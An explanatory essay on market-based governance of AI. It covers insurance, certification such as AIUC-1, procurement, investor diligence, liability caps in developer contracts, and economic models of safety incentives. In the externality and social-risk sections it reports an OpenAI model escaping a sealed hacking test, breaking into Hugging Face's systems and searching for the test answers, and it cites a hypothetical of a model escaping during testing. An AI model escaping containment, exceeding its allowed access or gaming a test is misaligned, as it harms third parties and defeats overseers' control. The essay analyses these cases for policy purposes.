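# Market-based governance of advanced AI: the case that markets can align profit with safety

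## What market-based governance of AI is

Market-based governance of AI, or market governance for short, means steering AI firms through the terms on which private parties insure, certify, finance or buy from them. Advocates argue that insurers, auditors, customers and investors can make safety more profitable than carelessness, and can do so sooner than a legislature. The main proposals all keep some role for government. The idea has precedents in fire and electrical insurance. It became practical for AI in 2025 and 2026, when more insurers began selling policies for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks such as answering calls or changing records with little supervision) and others moved to exclude AI from their ordinary policies.

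Suppose a software company listed on a stock exchange wants to put a voice agent on a large client's telephone lines. Real firms already set the conditions it would face. Its insurer would ask for test results. ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices and voice agents, obtained insurance for its agents through a certificate called AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). To earn it, the agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. The test scenarios copy real AI failures, from false answers to hidden instructions that hijack an agent.

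The client would have its own demands. If the client were Microsoft, its *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) would apply. The guide requires every supplier of AI systems either to have an independent assessor check it against the AI section of Microsoft's data-protection requirements or to hold a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Microsoft's purchasing software checks the supplier's status before a deal can go ahead and blocks the deal if the status is red.

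Shareholders also set conditions. Norges Bank Investment Management runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. In *Responsible artificial intelligence*, its chief executive, Tangen, and its head of governance, Ihenacho, hold boards accountable for how companies develop and use AI, and want AI systems "independently verified and regularly audited over time". This is by far the weakest of the three conditions. An insurer can refuse cover and Microsoft can refuse the contract, but the fund has only stated an expectation, and a company that ignores it risks difficult meetings and perhaps a hostile vote. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, goes a little further. It may oppose individual directors when poor oversight of AI has caused material harm to shareholders, according to Weil's *Glass Lewis Policies Affecting Directors Summary Chart 2026* (2026).

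The invented company is a deployer, a business that uses someone else's model in its own products or operations. The developer is the firm that trained and supplies the model. All three conditions apply to the deployer first. They affect the developer only if the deployer can pass them on, by bargaining over the contract or switching to another model.

### What it is not

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) defines market governance as any tool or process that gives people a financial reason to bring about results that society or the economy needs. This can cover anything from complete self-governance to government mandates with punitive enforcement, which makes the term hard to test. It is more useful to limit the term to cases where a private party with its own money at stake makes some safety measure a condition of doing business.

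Under direct regulation, by contrast, a public authority sets the rules and enforces them on firms itself. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) describes several kinds. Prescriptive rules dictate a firm's behaviour or technology. Licensing requires a firm to get permission before it can sell. Performance-based rules set a result, such as an accident rate, and let the firm choose the method, while management-based rules require the firm to assess its own risks and follow its plan for managing them. In each case the state imposes the penalty and the rule binds every firm within its scope, willing or not, whereas an insurer's conditions bind only firms that want the policy.

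Voluntary self-regulation is closer to market governance and more often confused with it. A firm or an industry writes its own rules, as when an AI developer publishes a safety policy. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, object that the regulator and the regulated are then the same party, with little but reputation to enforce the rules. Market governance is meant to avoid this problem by involving an outsider who loses money if the firm is careless. Clark and Hadfield give an example from the garment trade. After the Rana Plaza factory in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, European retailers such as H&M set up an accord on fire and building safety for the factories that supplied them, with outside arbitrators to enforce it and union representatives on its board. The rules therefore came from the factories' customers rather than the factories themselves.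 The two approaches can overlap, though. ElevenLabs, whose agents hold the AIUC-1 certificate, also contributes to the standard's requirements for voice agents, according to its *What is AIUC-1?*.

Taxes and tradable permits also work through prices, but a public authority sets either the price or the quantity. With a carbon tax, the state sets the price of a tonne of emissions and lets firms decide how much to emit. With tradable permits, the state sets the total and lets trading determine the price, as the United States did for sulphur dioxide from power plants under a 1990 law. In market governance, nobody sets a price or quantity on the public's behalf. An insurer bases its premium on the claims it expects to pay, and a customer's demands depend on what the customer fears. This difference matters for harms that no private party expects to pay for, because a legislature can tax them but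 an insurer has no reason to price them.

Real arrangements often mix the types. Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, while private companies took on the risk. A government that buys AI can also set terms as a customer. The US defence department does this on a huge scale, and its suppliers adapt their products to its contracts even though they are free to sell elsewhere.

### Five terms from economics and law

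The case for market governance, and most of the case against it, rests on a handful of terms.

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that produced it. In July 2026 the AI hosting company Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had moved through its systems for most of four days. OpenAI then acknowledged that the intruder was one of its models, which had escaped from a sealed test of hacking skill and searched for the answers. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, notes that Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI and therefore no terms to invoke.

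*Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger false information about fares, a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay him about 812 Canadian dollars.

*Information asymmetry* means that one party to a deal knows more about the risk than the other. A company applying for insurance knows which model its agent runs on, what the agent can access and whether anyone checks its work. The insurer mostly has to rely on what the company tells it.

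*Adverse selection* happens when an insurer cannot tell risky customers from safer ones and the riskiest are the most eager to buy insurance. A firm whose AI agent can move money without approval will want a policy more than a firm whose agent drafts emails. If both pay the same premium, the lower-risk firm may stop buying insurance.

*Moral hazard* means taking less care because someone else will bear the loss, as when a hospital buys insurance for its diagnostic AI and then stops paying doctors to review the output.

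Liability turns an externality back into a cost for the firm that caused it. The firm then wants insurance, and the insurer, who now carries the loss, has a reason to demand precautions. This process can fail if the law is weak or unclear, or if insurers know too little about the risks they cover. Hadfield and Freedman argue that insurers cannot price AI risk at all until governments settle who is liable for what. George Akerlof, Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in the 1970s that a market can shrink or vanish when one side cannot verify what the other side knows, and CSIS thinks this is now happening to AI insurance. CSIS cites a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, which found that underwriters (who assess risks and decide whether and on what terms to cover them) collect little data on how their customers use AI.

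### The four mechanisms

Tomei and colleagues name four mechanisms and give each a job. They do not regard the list as complete.

Insurance spreads risk by collecting premiums from many policyholders and paying the few who suffer losses. Insurers can also charge careless customers more or turn them down. Tomei and colleagues give the example of commercial property in the United States, where rising premiums led owners to put on new roofs. The same owners also accepted higher deductibles, agreeing to bear more of each loss themselves. Unlike a new roof, a higher deductible makes a building safer only if it makes the owner more careful.

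In an audit, an outsider examines a system or firm to discover information about it, and a certificate lets people who could never run the tests themselves rely on the result. For example, the video-call company Zoom hired the security firms Trail of Bits and NCC Group after its weak encryption became a scandal in 2020, and then introduced end-to-end encryption. Embarrassment and pressure from customers contributed to the change, but so did the US Federal Trade Commission, which reached a settlement with Zoom that same year over its security claims.

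Large buyers set standards through procurement by writing their requirements into contracts. Suppliers find it easier to meet those requirements in everything they sell than to build a separate product for one buyer. Walmart and Apple do this with labour and environmental rules. Tomei and colleagues also point to NASA, whose demands on Apollo contractors in the 1960s shaped aerospace practice for decades. They warn that the cost of meeting such requirements can keep smaller suppliers out.

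Investors use due diligence, the investigation they make before committing money, to decide where to put their capital. For AI, this still relies largely on questionnaires. Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) introduced questions for venture capitalists about matters such as a start-up's dependence on a single model supplier and hidden weaknesses in its governance. Investors can still go ahead with a deal after a bad answer. Radical Ventures, a venture firm with its own screening framework, suggests that an investor who finds a safety risk might make sure the company has enough money to fix it.

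Tomei and colleagues' historical example of due diligence is BP after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. BP paid $65 billion in clean-up costs and legal settlements, its market value fell by 55 per cent, and Tomei and colleagues credit investors with forcing better disclosure and safety afterwards. BP is an odd example, because the investors acted after the disaster, and courts and public authorities imposed much of the cost that alarmed them. NASA is a government agency, and a federal regulator was behind Zoom's reforms. Three of the four examples thus involve the state, which fits Tomei and colleagues' own concession that market forces alone cannot adequately protect society's interests.

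A formula in the same paper shows what the mechanisms are meant to change. The risk-adjusted value (RAV) of an AI project to the firm that undertakes it is

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

E(X) is the average return the firm expects. σ(X) is the standard deviation of that return, which measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around the average, and λ measures how strongly the firm dislikes that spread. Suppose a company expects $10 million from an agent, with a standard deviation of $4 million, and λ is 0.5. The project is then worth $8 million to the company. If testing and an insurance policy reduce the standard deviation to $2 million, the value rises to $9 million, so the company should be willing to pay up to $1 million for the two together. But E(X) counts only the firm's own returns, so the calculation leaves out harm to third parties unless the firm has to pay for it.

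### Where the idea comes from

The first precedent advocates cite is fire insurance. In 1835 Zachariah Allen, a mill owner in Rhode Island, asked his insurer for a lower premium because he had made his mill safer from fire. The insurer refused, so Allen and other mill owners founded a mutual company that insured only well-protected factories and inspected them. In 1896 fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which still drafts many of the fire codes in force in the United States.

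Electrical safety testing developed in the same way at almost the same time. Insurers worried about the wiring at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair and sent an engineer, William Merrill, to inspect it. The next year, he used insurers' money to open a testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Manufacturers submitted their products, the laboratory listed those that passed, and buyers and building inspectors came to look for the UL mark. US workplace rules now require many electrical products to be tested by government-recognised laboratories.

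CSIS stresses that insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its fire code and set prices accordingly, which gives local governments a reason to adopt the codes and keep to them. Hadfield and Freedman stress that an NFPA code has no legal force until a state adopts it. Both are right, since private bodies supplied the expertise and the state made the codes binding. Fires were also frequent and mostly separate, so early fire insurers could learn the risk by counting them. But insurers have little claims history for AI agents, and Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that this makes the risk hard to price.

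The modern proposal for AI dates from 2019, when Jack Clark of OpenAI and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto drafted their paper on regulatory markets. They wanted governments to set the outcomes, license private regulators to pursue them, and require AI companies to buy services from one of them. In 2025, Tomei and colleagues widened the subject to institutions that need no new licence or mandate. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff gave reason for doubt the same year. They studied the record of insurance against cyberattacks and concluded, as CSIS summarises them, that it had largely failed to make firms more secure.

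By late 2026 insurers and lawmakers are settling these questions in practice. US state insurance commissioners have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to add AI exclusions, clauses that remove AI losses from a policy. States including California have begun to write private assessors of AI into law. In October the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, joined AIUC to launch an assurance certificate for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

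## The argument that markets can align profit with safety

Advocates of market governance argue that customers, insurers, lenders and shareholders can use their existing arrangements with a company that wants to use AI to set safety conditions, without a new law or agency. Firms already respond to insurance premiums, sales and the cost of capital, and buyers hesitate over a technology whose risks they cannot judge. A firm that makes its AI safer, and can prove it, should therefore pay less for insurance, sell more and raise money more cheaply.

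Terms of this kind can have great force. CSIS gives the example of Iranian oil. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used financial sanctions to cut off liability insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's exports plummeted. This took government action, but it worked because nearly all major oil terminals already required tankers to have that insurance.

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives four commercial reasons for an insurer to try to prevent accidents rather than simply charge for them. Lower risk allows lower premiums, which attract customers. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it saves the payout on any accident that doesn't happen. Large corporate clients often want help managing risk as much as they want cover. An insurer also has to pick its customers carefully, which forces it to learn what good practice looks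 like.

An insurer may pay for precautions that no single customer would buy. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door, but its owner earns nothing from that. A company that insures the whole street has fewer claims to pay when those houses don't catch fire. Trout works for AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, and so has a stake in the argument, though the research predates the job.

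Copyright provides an example from AI itself. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers against copyright claims over the output of its AI tools, and within months OpenAI, Adobe and others were making similar promises. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue that the promise became a competitive requirement because it was a credible sign of quality. (Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC.) They add that smaller vendors have bought insurance so they can make similar promises, and that this insurance comes with conditions set by the insurer. The episode shows how fast rivals can copy a protective term, but it is weaker evidence about safety, because a developer can keep this promise by paying claims without changing the model.

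Trout expects AI developers to take too little care if left alone. They are racing for a market that could be worth trillions of dollars. Each pays the full cost of its safety research, while its rivals get much of the benefit. All of them would suffer if one company's accident turned the public against AI, as the Three Mile Island accident helped turn it against nuclear power, but each would rather someone else paid to prevent it. A catastrophe could also cost a developer more than it owns, and young companies with optimistic founders tend to neglect rare disasters. Trout hopes that an insurer, which has its own capital at risk and is not in the race, will be more cautious.

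### The six premises

For market pressure to make AI safer, and to do it sooner than legislation, six things have to be true.

1. Harm comes back to the firm as a cost. The cost might be damages, a fine, a lost customer or a higher premium. If the harm falls on strangers who cannot sue, the firm has nothing to insure against and no financial reason to prevent it.

2. Outsiders can tell safer systems from less safe ones. An insurer that cannot do this has to charge careful and careless firms the same, and customers and investors have nothing to go on either. The careful firm then pays for precautions and gets no return on them.

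3. Insurers reduce risk as well as pricing it. If they only collect premiums and pay claims, insurance spreads the losses around and may add to them, because a firm with cover has less to fear from an accident. Trout replies that even a crude premium does some good. If it rises with the scale of a firm's AI business, it discourages the firm from expanding recklessly, although it gives no reward for better testing.

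4. Customers and investors reward safety. They have to want it enough to give up some capability, speed or money. Otherwise the safer developer loses business to a cheaper or faster rival, and its investors notice.

5. Losses stay within what firms and insurers can pay. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion runs a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The harm averages $10 million a year. The developer can lose only what it has, so its own loss averages $100,000 a year, and if it cares only about averages it will spend no more than that to remove the danger. An insurer could close the gap only if it could pay the rest.

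6. Market terms adjust faster than law. If they don't, the case for markets loses its main advantage over legislation. CSIS argues that insurers decided what corporate cybersecurity looked like in practice while Congress debated it for decades. But the cyber insurance market itself took about 20 years to mature. An insurer can exclude a risk at the next renewal, whereas it may need many years of claims to work out which precautions deserve a discount.

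Some of these premises matter more than others. If the harm a firm causes never affects its profits, or nobody can tell a safe system from a dangerous one, the argument fails almost completely. Insurers and customers can partly stand in for each other, since either can discipline a firm when the other doesn't. If some losses are too big to pay, the argument may still hold for ordinary accidents. Slow markets would still exert pressure on firms, but there would be less reason to prefer them to a statute.

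### A formula for what the firm counts

The formula from Tomei and colleagues, RAV = E(X) − λσ(X), shows how a firm can prefer a safer project out of self-interest. It subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the expected return, and the penalty grows with λ, the firm's aversion to uncertainty. For example, a firm might choose between two versions of an AI agent that handles payments. Version A acts alone. Version B waits for a person to approve large transfers, so it earns a little less but its results vary much less.

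| Project | Expected return | Standard deviation | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 96 | 80 |
| B | 95 | 10 | 94 | 90 |

A firm that gives little weight to uncertainty (λ = 0.1) subtracts 4 points from A and 1 from B, so it picks A by 96 to 94. A firm that gives it more weight (λ = 0.5) subtracts 20 and 5, so it picks B by 90 to 80. The choice switches at λ = 1/6, where the penalty for A's extra uncertainty equals its 5 points of extra return.

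Customers and insurers can change a firm's choice without changing its attitude to risk. Suppose some clients refuse to buy an agent that moves large sums without approval, and A loses sales worth 3. Its score at λ = 0.1 falls from 96 to 93, and even the bold firm now prefers B. An insurance discount of 3 for B would have the same effect. But if being first to market made A worth 150, A's score would still be 143 after the lost sales, and the firm would choose it anyway. Market pressure works best where the safe and dangerous choices are already close in profit, and in a race for a huge market they may be far apart.

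Tomei and colleagues add a second equation for investors who lack good information:

λ(I) = λ₀e^(sI)

Here λ₀ is how much a well-informed investor dislikes uncertainty, I is the size of the information gap, and s sets the direction and strength of the gap's effect. With no gap, λ equals λ₀. A gap makes investors too timid when s is positive and too bold when s is negative.

An investor with λ₀ = 0.2 would score A at 92 and B at 93, and so choose B. If a lack of bad news halves λ to 0.1 (sI of about −0.7), the investor switches to A. If alarming headlines raise λ to 0.5 (sI of about 0.9), B still beats A, but its score drops to 90. An investor who could earn a certain 92 elsewhere would then turn B down, although B was the better choice with good information.

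The formula uses only the product of λ and σ, so the decision is the same whether the investor's mistake is in λ or, perhaps more naturally, in the estimate of σ. Tomei and colleagues propose standardised disclosure, which would narrow the gap and bring λ back towards λ₀, whether it is too high or too low.

### Whether safety speeds adoption

The argument's most attractive claim is that safer AI will spread faster. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2025 that where companies govern AI robustly, "growth and adoption are stronger and faster". CSIS describes a virtuous circle in which firms adopt good practices to lower their insurance premiums, the practices become standard and therefore cheaper, and more firms become willing to use the technology. Trout and colleagues point out that some techniques that made chatbots safer also made them easier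 to steer, and so more useful. They warn that a disaster could stall AI, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl stalled nuclear power for a generation.

Some developers agree, including Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei, who told students that "it's actually really good for business to be safe" because most businesses do not want unsafe models, according to The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility*. But she also acknowledged a new tension over how quickly to deploy more capable models, and said Anthropic had delayed the release of its most capable one over cybersecurity concerns. In that case safety slowed adoption, at least for a while. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted more bluntly that the company struggles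 to balance safety with profits.

The best figures on demand come from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, which surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six large markets. CSIS reports that more than 90 per cent said they needed cover tailored to AI, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10 per cent more in premiums for it. CSIS also calls generative AI the most rapidly adopted technology in history, and most of that adoption took place before insurers sold much explicit AI cover, so the demand for cover doesn't mean that companies have held back from AI for lack of it.

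However, most companies' ordinary policies did cover AI during those years, because insurers had not yet excluded it. The spread of exclusions will therefore be a better test of insurers' influence. If companies that lose their cover slow down or cancel AI projects, the advocates are right about how much insurance matters. If they carry on without it, insurers have much less influence than CSIS believes.

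A further complication, suggested by Tomei and colleagues' second equation, is that better information speeds up adoption among buyers who are too timid but slows it among those who are too bold. A hospital may be holding back a useful diagnostic tool while a start-up rushes out a dangerous agent, and an accurate test should encourage the hospital and stop the start-up. Slowing the start-up would improve safety, but it is hard to promote as a way to speed up AI.

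### Risk to the firm and risk to society

Suppose that both versions of the payments agent leak information about people who have never dealt with the firm. The leaks cause these people an expected harm of 30, and the people cannot trace the leaks. The firm's scores for the two versions remain 96 and 94 at λ = 0.1, and 80 and 90 at λ = 0.5, because the 30 does not appear in anyone's accounts. If a repair costing 5 would stop the leaks, the firm would count it as a loss of 5 and refuse it, although society would gain 25. If the law made the firm pay for the whole harm, the same repair would raise either score by at least 25.

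Private risk is the chance that the firm's own returns fall short of expectations. Social risk includes harm to anyone, whether or not the firm pays for it. A product can bring its maker a steady income and still be dangerous to strangers, so an investor can't learn anything about social risk from a low σ unless the harm affects the firm's returns.

How well it gets back depends on who the victims are. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sorts accidents by whether they hurt customers or outsiders, and by size. The large accidents are rare ones that cost more than $100 million. These are his examples for AI:

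| | Harm to customers | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A consumer takes a model's faulty advice | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted material |
| Large and rare | A coding agent puts a bug in a major platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes |

The argument for markets applies most naturally to small, frequent harm to customers. A customer who gets bad advice can complain, demand a lower price or leave, which puts pressure on the supplier even if nobody goes to court. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell have argued that market pressure can partly or wholly replace liability for accidents like these. But in the theoretical work that Trout reviews, firms take less care when their customers can see less of the danger. Reputation can partly offset this, but less so as competition increases.

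Outsiders have no purchases to withdraw, so they depend much more on the law. The argument is weakest for large accidents that harm them, because ordinary market pressure is weak and the damage may exceed what the firm can pay. Trout published the example of the escaped model in December 2025. Seven months later, an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, although the damage was far less than $100 million.

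### How far the pressure reaches up the supply chain

Even when a customer is harmed, the deployer usually bears the financial loss first. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes how that loss might also affect developers. Once it is clear who bears a risk, businesses that build on a model have a financial reason to prefer one that has passed an audit, which gives developers a reason to seek audits.

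Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out with a formal model how strong this effect might be. One developer supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The model saves them money, but now and then it gives bad advice, say about the legal terms of a cancellation, and the agency's reputation suffers. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

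c = a + b/n^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra accident cost when there is very little safety training, n is the effective amount of safety data, and β measures how quickly more data helps. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves the accident term. Both the developer and the agency can pay for data. The developer's helps every agency, while an agency's own data fits its business better.

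The developer moves first and decides how much to spend on safety. It then bargains over a fee with each agency separately. The agencies add their own safety training and compete for travellers. Tsoy assumes that accidents cost the developer nothing directly, but the developer may still invest in safety because agencies will pay more for a model that does less harm to their reputations.

However, the developer collects only part of the gain from better safety training. Suppose it charges a flat subscription and has 40 per cent of the bargaining power. If the training would be worth $10 million to the agencies together, the developer can expect about $4 million in higher fees, so it would turn down training that cost $5 million, even though the industry as a whole would be $5 million better off. The agencies would willingly share the cost, but each one bargains alone. The developer invests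 even less if it charges by the amount of text processed, because that fee makes each sale more expensive for the agencies and brings in less profit.

The agencies, by contrast, can each use safety to take business from the others, so they generally invest more in it than would maximise the industry's joint profit. This supports the argument, but only for deployers. The incentive is weak at the top of the chain, where a single improvement would help everyone.

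Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors that more training can reduce, but not catastrophes. It also assumes that accidents cost the agencies money, and its main measure of welfare excludes the harm accidents do to consumers. Within those limits, it supports the conclusion that customers can make a developer safer without a lawsuit, though often by less than they would jointly be willing to pay for.

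### What the advocates concede

Tomei and colleagues do not think that markets are enough on their own. Franklin, one of the three, has since co-written a paper that makes much the same concession, though about markets among AI agents rather than insurance for AI firms. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls markets "a natural mechanism" for giving good incentives to networks of agents that trade and work with one another, but market design is only one of its four layers of defence. The others are the safety of each agent, monitoring and regulation.

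Most other advocates also want some government involvement, but they differ over how much. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats compulsory audits as a hedge in case market forces prove too weak, for example because harm to outsiders is unpriced, but warns that a mandate could burden innovators for too little benefit. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never reduces total investment in safety, but one that is too strict could drive the developer out of the market. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report from the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues that insurers could offer AI policies with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if the whole industry coordinates. It suggests special arrangements for catastrophes, which might include government backstops.

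Trout agrees with sceptics that AI insurance will not work well without help from public policy. That help would start with clearer liability rules and more openness about incidents, so that insurers gain more from preventing harm than from hiring lawyers to deny it. For catastrophes, Trout would like the leading developers to form a mutual, an insurer they own together that charges each developer according to its risk. If they don't and the market still falls short, the government could make the insurance compulsory and more or less force insurers to provide it through a joint pool.

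## Whether the harm AI causes comes back to its developer as a cost

The first premise is that harm comes back to the firm as a cost. How much of it comes back depends largely on the liability rule.

Under *negligence*, a firm pays for harm only if it took less care than a reasonable firm would have. Under *strict liability*, it pays however careful it was. Suppose an AI agent would do $10 million of harm a year to strangers, and $2 million of testing would cut that to $4 million. Either rule gives the firm a reason to test. But under negligence, the careful firm owes nothing for the remaining $4 million of harm, so the strangers bear it. Under strict liability, the firm pays for that harm too, which brings its total bill to $6 million.

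If the agent earns $5 million a year before these costs, the firm makes $3 million under negligence and keeps selling it. Under strict liability it loses $1 million and withdraws the agent. Withdrawal is better for society if the $5 million measures all the good the agent does. If users gain far more than they pay, strict liability may drive a useful product off the market. The Hyperdimensional essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that American law limited liability for Covid vaccines, SpaceX launches and mobile phone towers, and argues that innovation tends to flourish where such limits exist.

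If a developer isn't liable for harm to others, it pays no liability insurance premium that safer practice could reduce. Firms can still insure against their own losses, as they insure buildings against fire, but that insurance puts pressure to reduce risk on the firm that suffers the loss, which in AI is usually the deployer.

### Following one loss through the contracts

Suppose a software company pays a developer $200,000 a year for a model and builds an agent on it. The model makes an error, the agent corrupts clients' accounts, and the company loses $5 million. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Under those terms, the company could recover at most $200,000, or 4 per cent of its loss.

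The $200,000 is the most the company could recover, and it might recover less. Anthropic supplies the model "as is", gives no warranty that its output is accurate, and makes the customer responsible for deciding whether a person should review that output. The terms also exclude damages for lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data, which may be most of what the company lost.

OpenAI's 2025 services agreement has much the same cap, but lifts it for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026), a record from a service that monitors online contracts, shows the same exceptions in OpenAI's January 2026 business terms. A customer who proved gross negligence might recover far more, but gross negligence is much harder to prove than an ordinary mistake. Caps like these are normal in software, and a large customer may be able to negotiate a higher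 one.

Both developers make an exception for intellectual property. If someone sues the customer because a model's output infringes copyright, the developer defends the case and pays the judgment, with no cap. But OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, withdraw the protection if the customer disabled or ignored relevant citation, filtering or safety features. Advocates want insurers to set conditions like this, but the developers have so far set them for copyright and not for agents that corrupt accounts.

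Customers may also have to reimburse the developer. OpenAI's services agreement requires customers to cover third-party claims related to the applications they build, and the liability cap does not limit what they owe. Someone harmed by such an application never signed the contract and can sue OpenAI, but OpenAI may then recover the cost from the customer. Anthropic's customers have a narrower obligation, which covers claims that arise from their own inputs or from breaches of its usage rules.

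| Source of the $5 million loss | Developer pays | Deployer pays |
|---|---|---|
| A model error costs the deployer money (no gross negligence) | At most $0.2 million | At least $4.8 million |
| A copyright holder wins a suit over the output, and the developer's promise applies | $5 million | Nothing |
| A stranger harmed by the deployer's application wins against OpenAI, which then enforces its right to reimbursement | Nothing | $5 million |

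The cap still applies when the software company is insured. An insurer that pays the company's claim usually takes over the company's right to sue, but it can recover no more from the developer than the company could. The insurer will therefore impose its conditions on the deployer, because it can still reduce its losses there.

None of these contracts applies when a model does harm before any customer has used it. In the Hugging Face intrusion, there was no deployer to share the cost and no contract to cap it, so whether OpenAI has to pay for such harm depends entirely on the law.

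### Whether prices pass the cost back

Even if a developer owes its customers almost nothing, their losses may still limit the fees it can charge. Tsoy models the extent of this effect for one developer that supplies several competing deployers and bears no accident costs itself. Because each party anticipates later decisions, Tsoy solves the model backwards, starting with the deployers' competition for customers, then their safety training, the fees, and finally the developer's own safety training.

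Tsoy writes the effective amount of safety data as

effective data = k + n^ρ

where k is the deployer's own data, n is the developer's (counting the model's baseline safety), and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the developer's data carries over to the deployer's business. If ρ is 0.5, then 10,000 of the developer's examples do the work of 100 of the deployer's.

Each deployer has a target:

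target = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

As before, b is the extra accident cost when there is very little safety training, and β measures how quickly more data helps. A is how strongly the deployer's profit depends on its costs, and λ is the price of data. The deployer buys enough data to make up the difference between its target and the developer's training. If the target is 1,000 and the developer's training is worth 300, the deployer adds 700.

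Greater liability raises b. If β is 0.5 and a change in the law doubles what deployers pay for each accident, their target rises by 59 per cent and accidents fall by about 21 per cent. Accidents fall by less than half because each further batch of data prevents fewer of them than the last.

Under these formulas, competition can also lead deployers to invest more than would maximise the industry's profits but less than would be best for the public. With four deployers selling moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each one's target is 59 per cent above the level that would maximise their joint profit, but about 8 per cent below the best level when customers' gain from cheaper services is also counted.

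The developer collects only part of what its training is worth to the deployers, so it can buy far less data than would maximise the industry's profit. If it charges a flat subscription, has 40 per cent of the bargaining power, and ρ is 0.5, it buys only 16 per cent of that amount.

As long as deployers make up this shortfall, safety becomes more expensive but the product is no less safe, because each deployer pays for work the developer could have done once for all of them. However, deployers can't fix every fault. A travel agency can train its chatbot to stop giving legal advice, but it can do nothing about an AI model that breaks out of the developer's own test. Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophic risk.

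Tsoy also considers a version in which the developer is liable for accidents, and finds similar results. This makes sense if the two firms can bargain freely, because a developer that expects to pay for accidents can ask for a higher fee. Which firm in the supply chain is liable may therefore matter less than whether either of them is. People outside the supply chain take no part in the bargaining, so if neither firm is liable to them, the fee will not reflect their losses.

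In this model, minimum safety rules never lower total investment, but mild ones may not raise it. A rule that requires less of deployers than their own target changes nothing. A stricter one makes them invest more, and the developer doesn't cut back in response. If the rule applies to the developer instead, deployers reduce their own training by no more than the developer adds. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and warns that deployers may stop using the developer's model if a rule costs them too much.

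In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find that a weak rule on deployers alone can make the final product less safe. In a simple version of their model, the developer builds in some safety and the deployer adds more. Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, the two split the revenue equally, and each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds.

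| Rule | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| The final product must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| The developer must reach 2 and the final product 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the second case the developer knows that the deployer has to reach a safety level of 1.6 anyway, so it leaves all the work to the deployer. Safety falls from 2 to 1.6, and the developer's profit rises. The third case is much better for everyone. Each firm earns half the revenue from the other's investment, so both gain if both invest more. Neither would do so alone, but the two rules commit them both to it.

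According to Tsoy, the results differ because Laufer and colleagues simplified costs and did not model competition and bargaining directly. Whether the firms bargain before or after the developer invests probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the two firms agree on their shares before either invests, so the developer loses nothing by leaving costs to the deployer. In Tsoy's model, they bargain after the developer has invested, and a developer that has left more work undone gets a lower fee. Real contracts are closer to Tsoy's model in at least one respect, since Anthropic can change its published prices at 30 days' notice.

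The backfiring result is still a warning about current practice. If courts hold deployers to a modest standard and contracts cap what developers owe them, deployers bear most of the burden, much as in the second row of the table.

### Where the law stands

No American federal statute sets out when an AI developer must pay for the harm its models cause. Negligence and product liability law apply in principle but fit software badly. Hyperdimensional explains that most of this law deals with harm in the physical world, and that lawyers have struggled to define reasonable care for a software developer. American courts also tend to reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. Even for physical products, strict liability for design defects is now closer to negligence, because since 1998 the leading guidance for judges has treated a design as defective only after weighing its risks against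 its usefulness.

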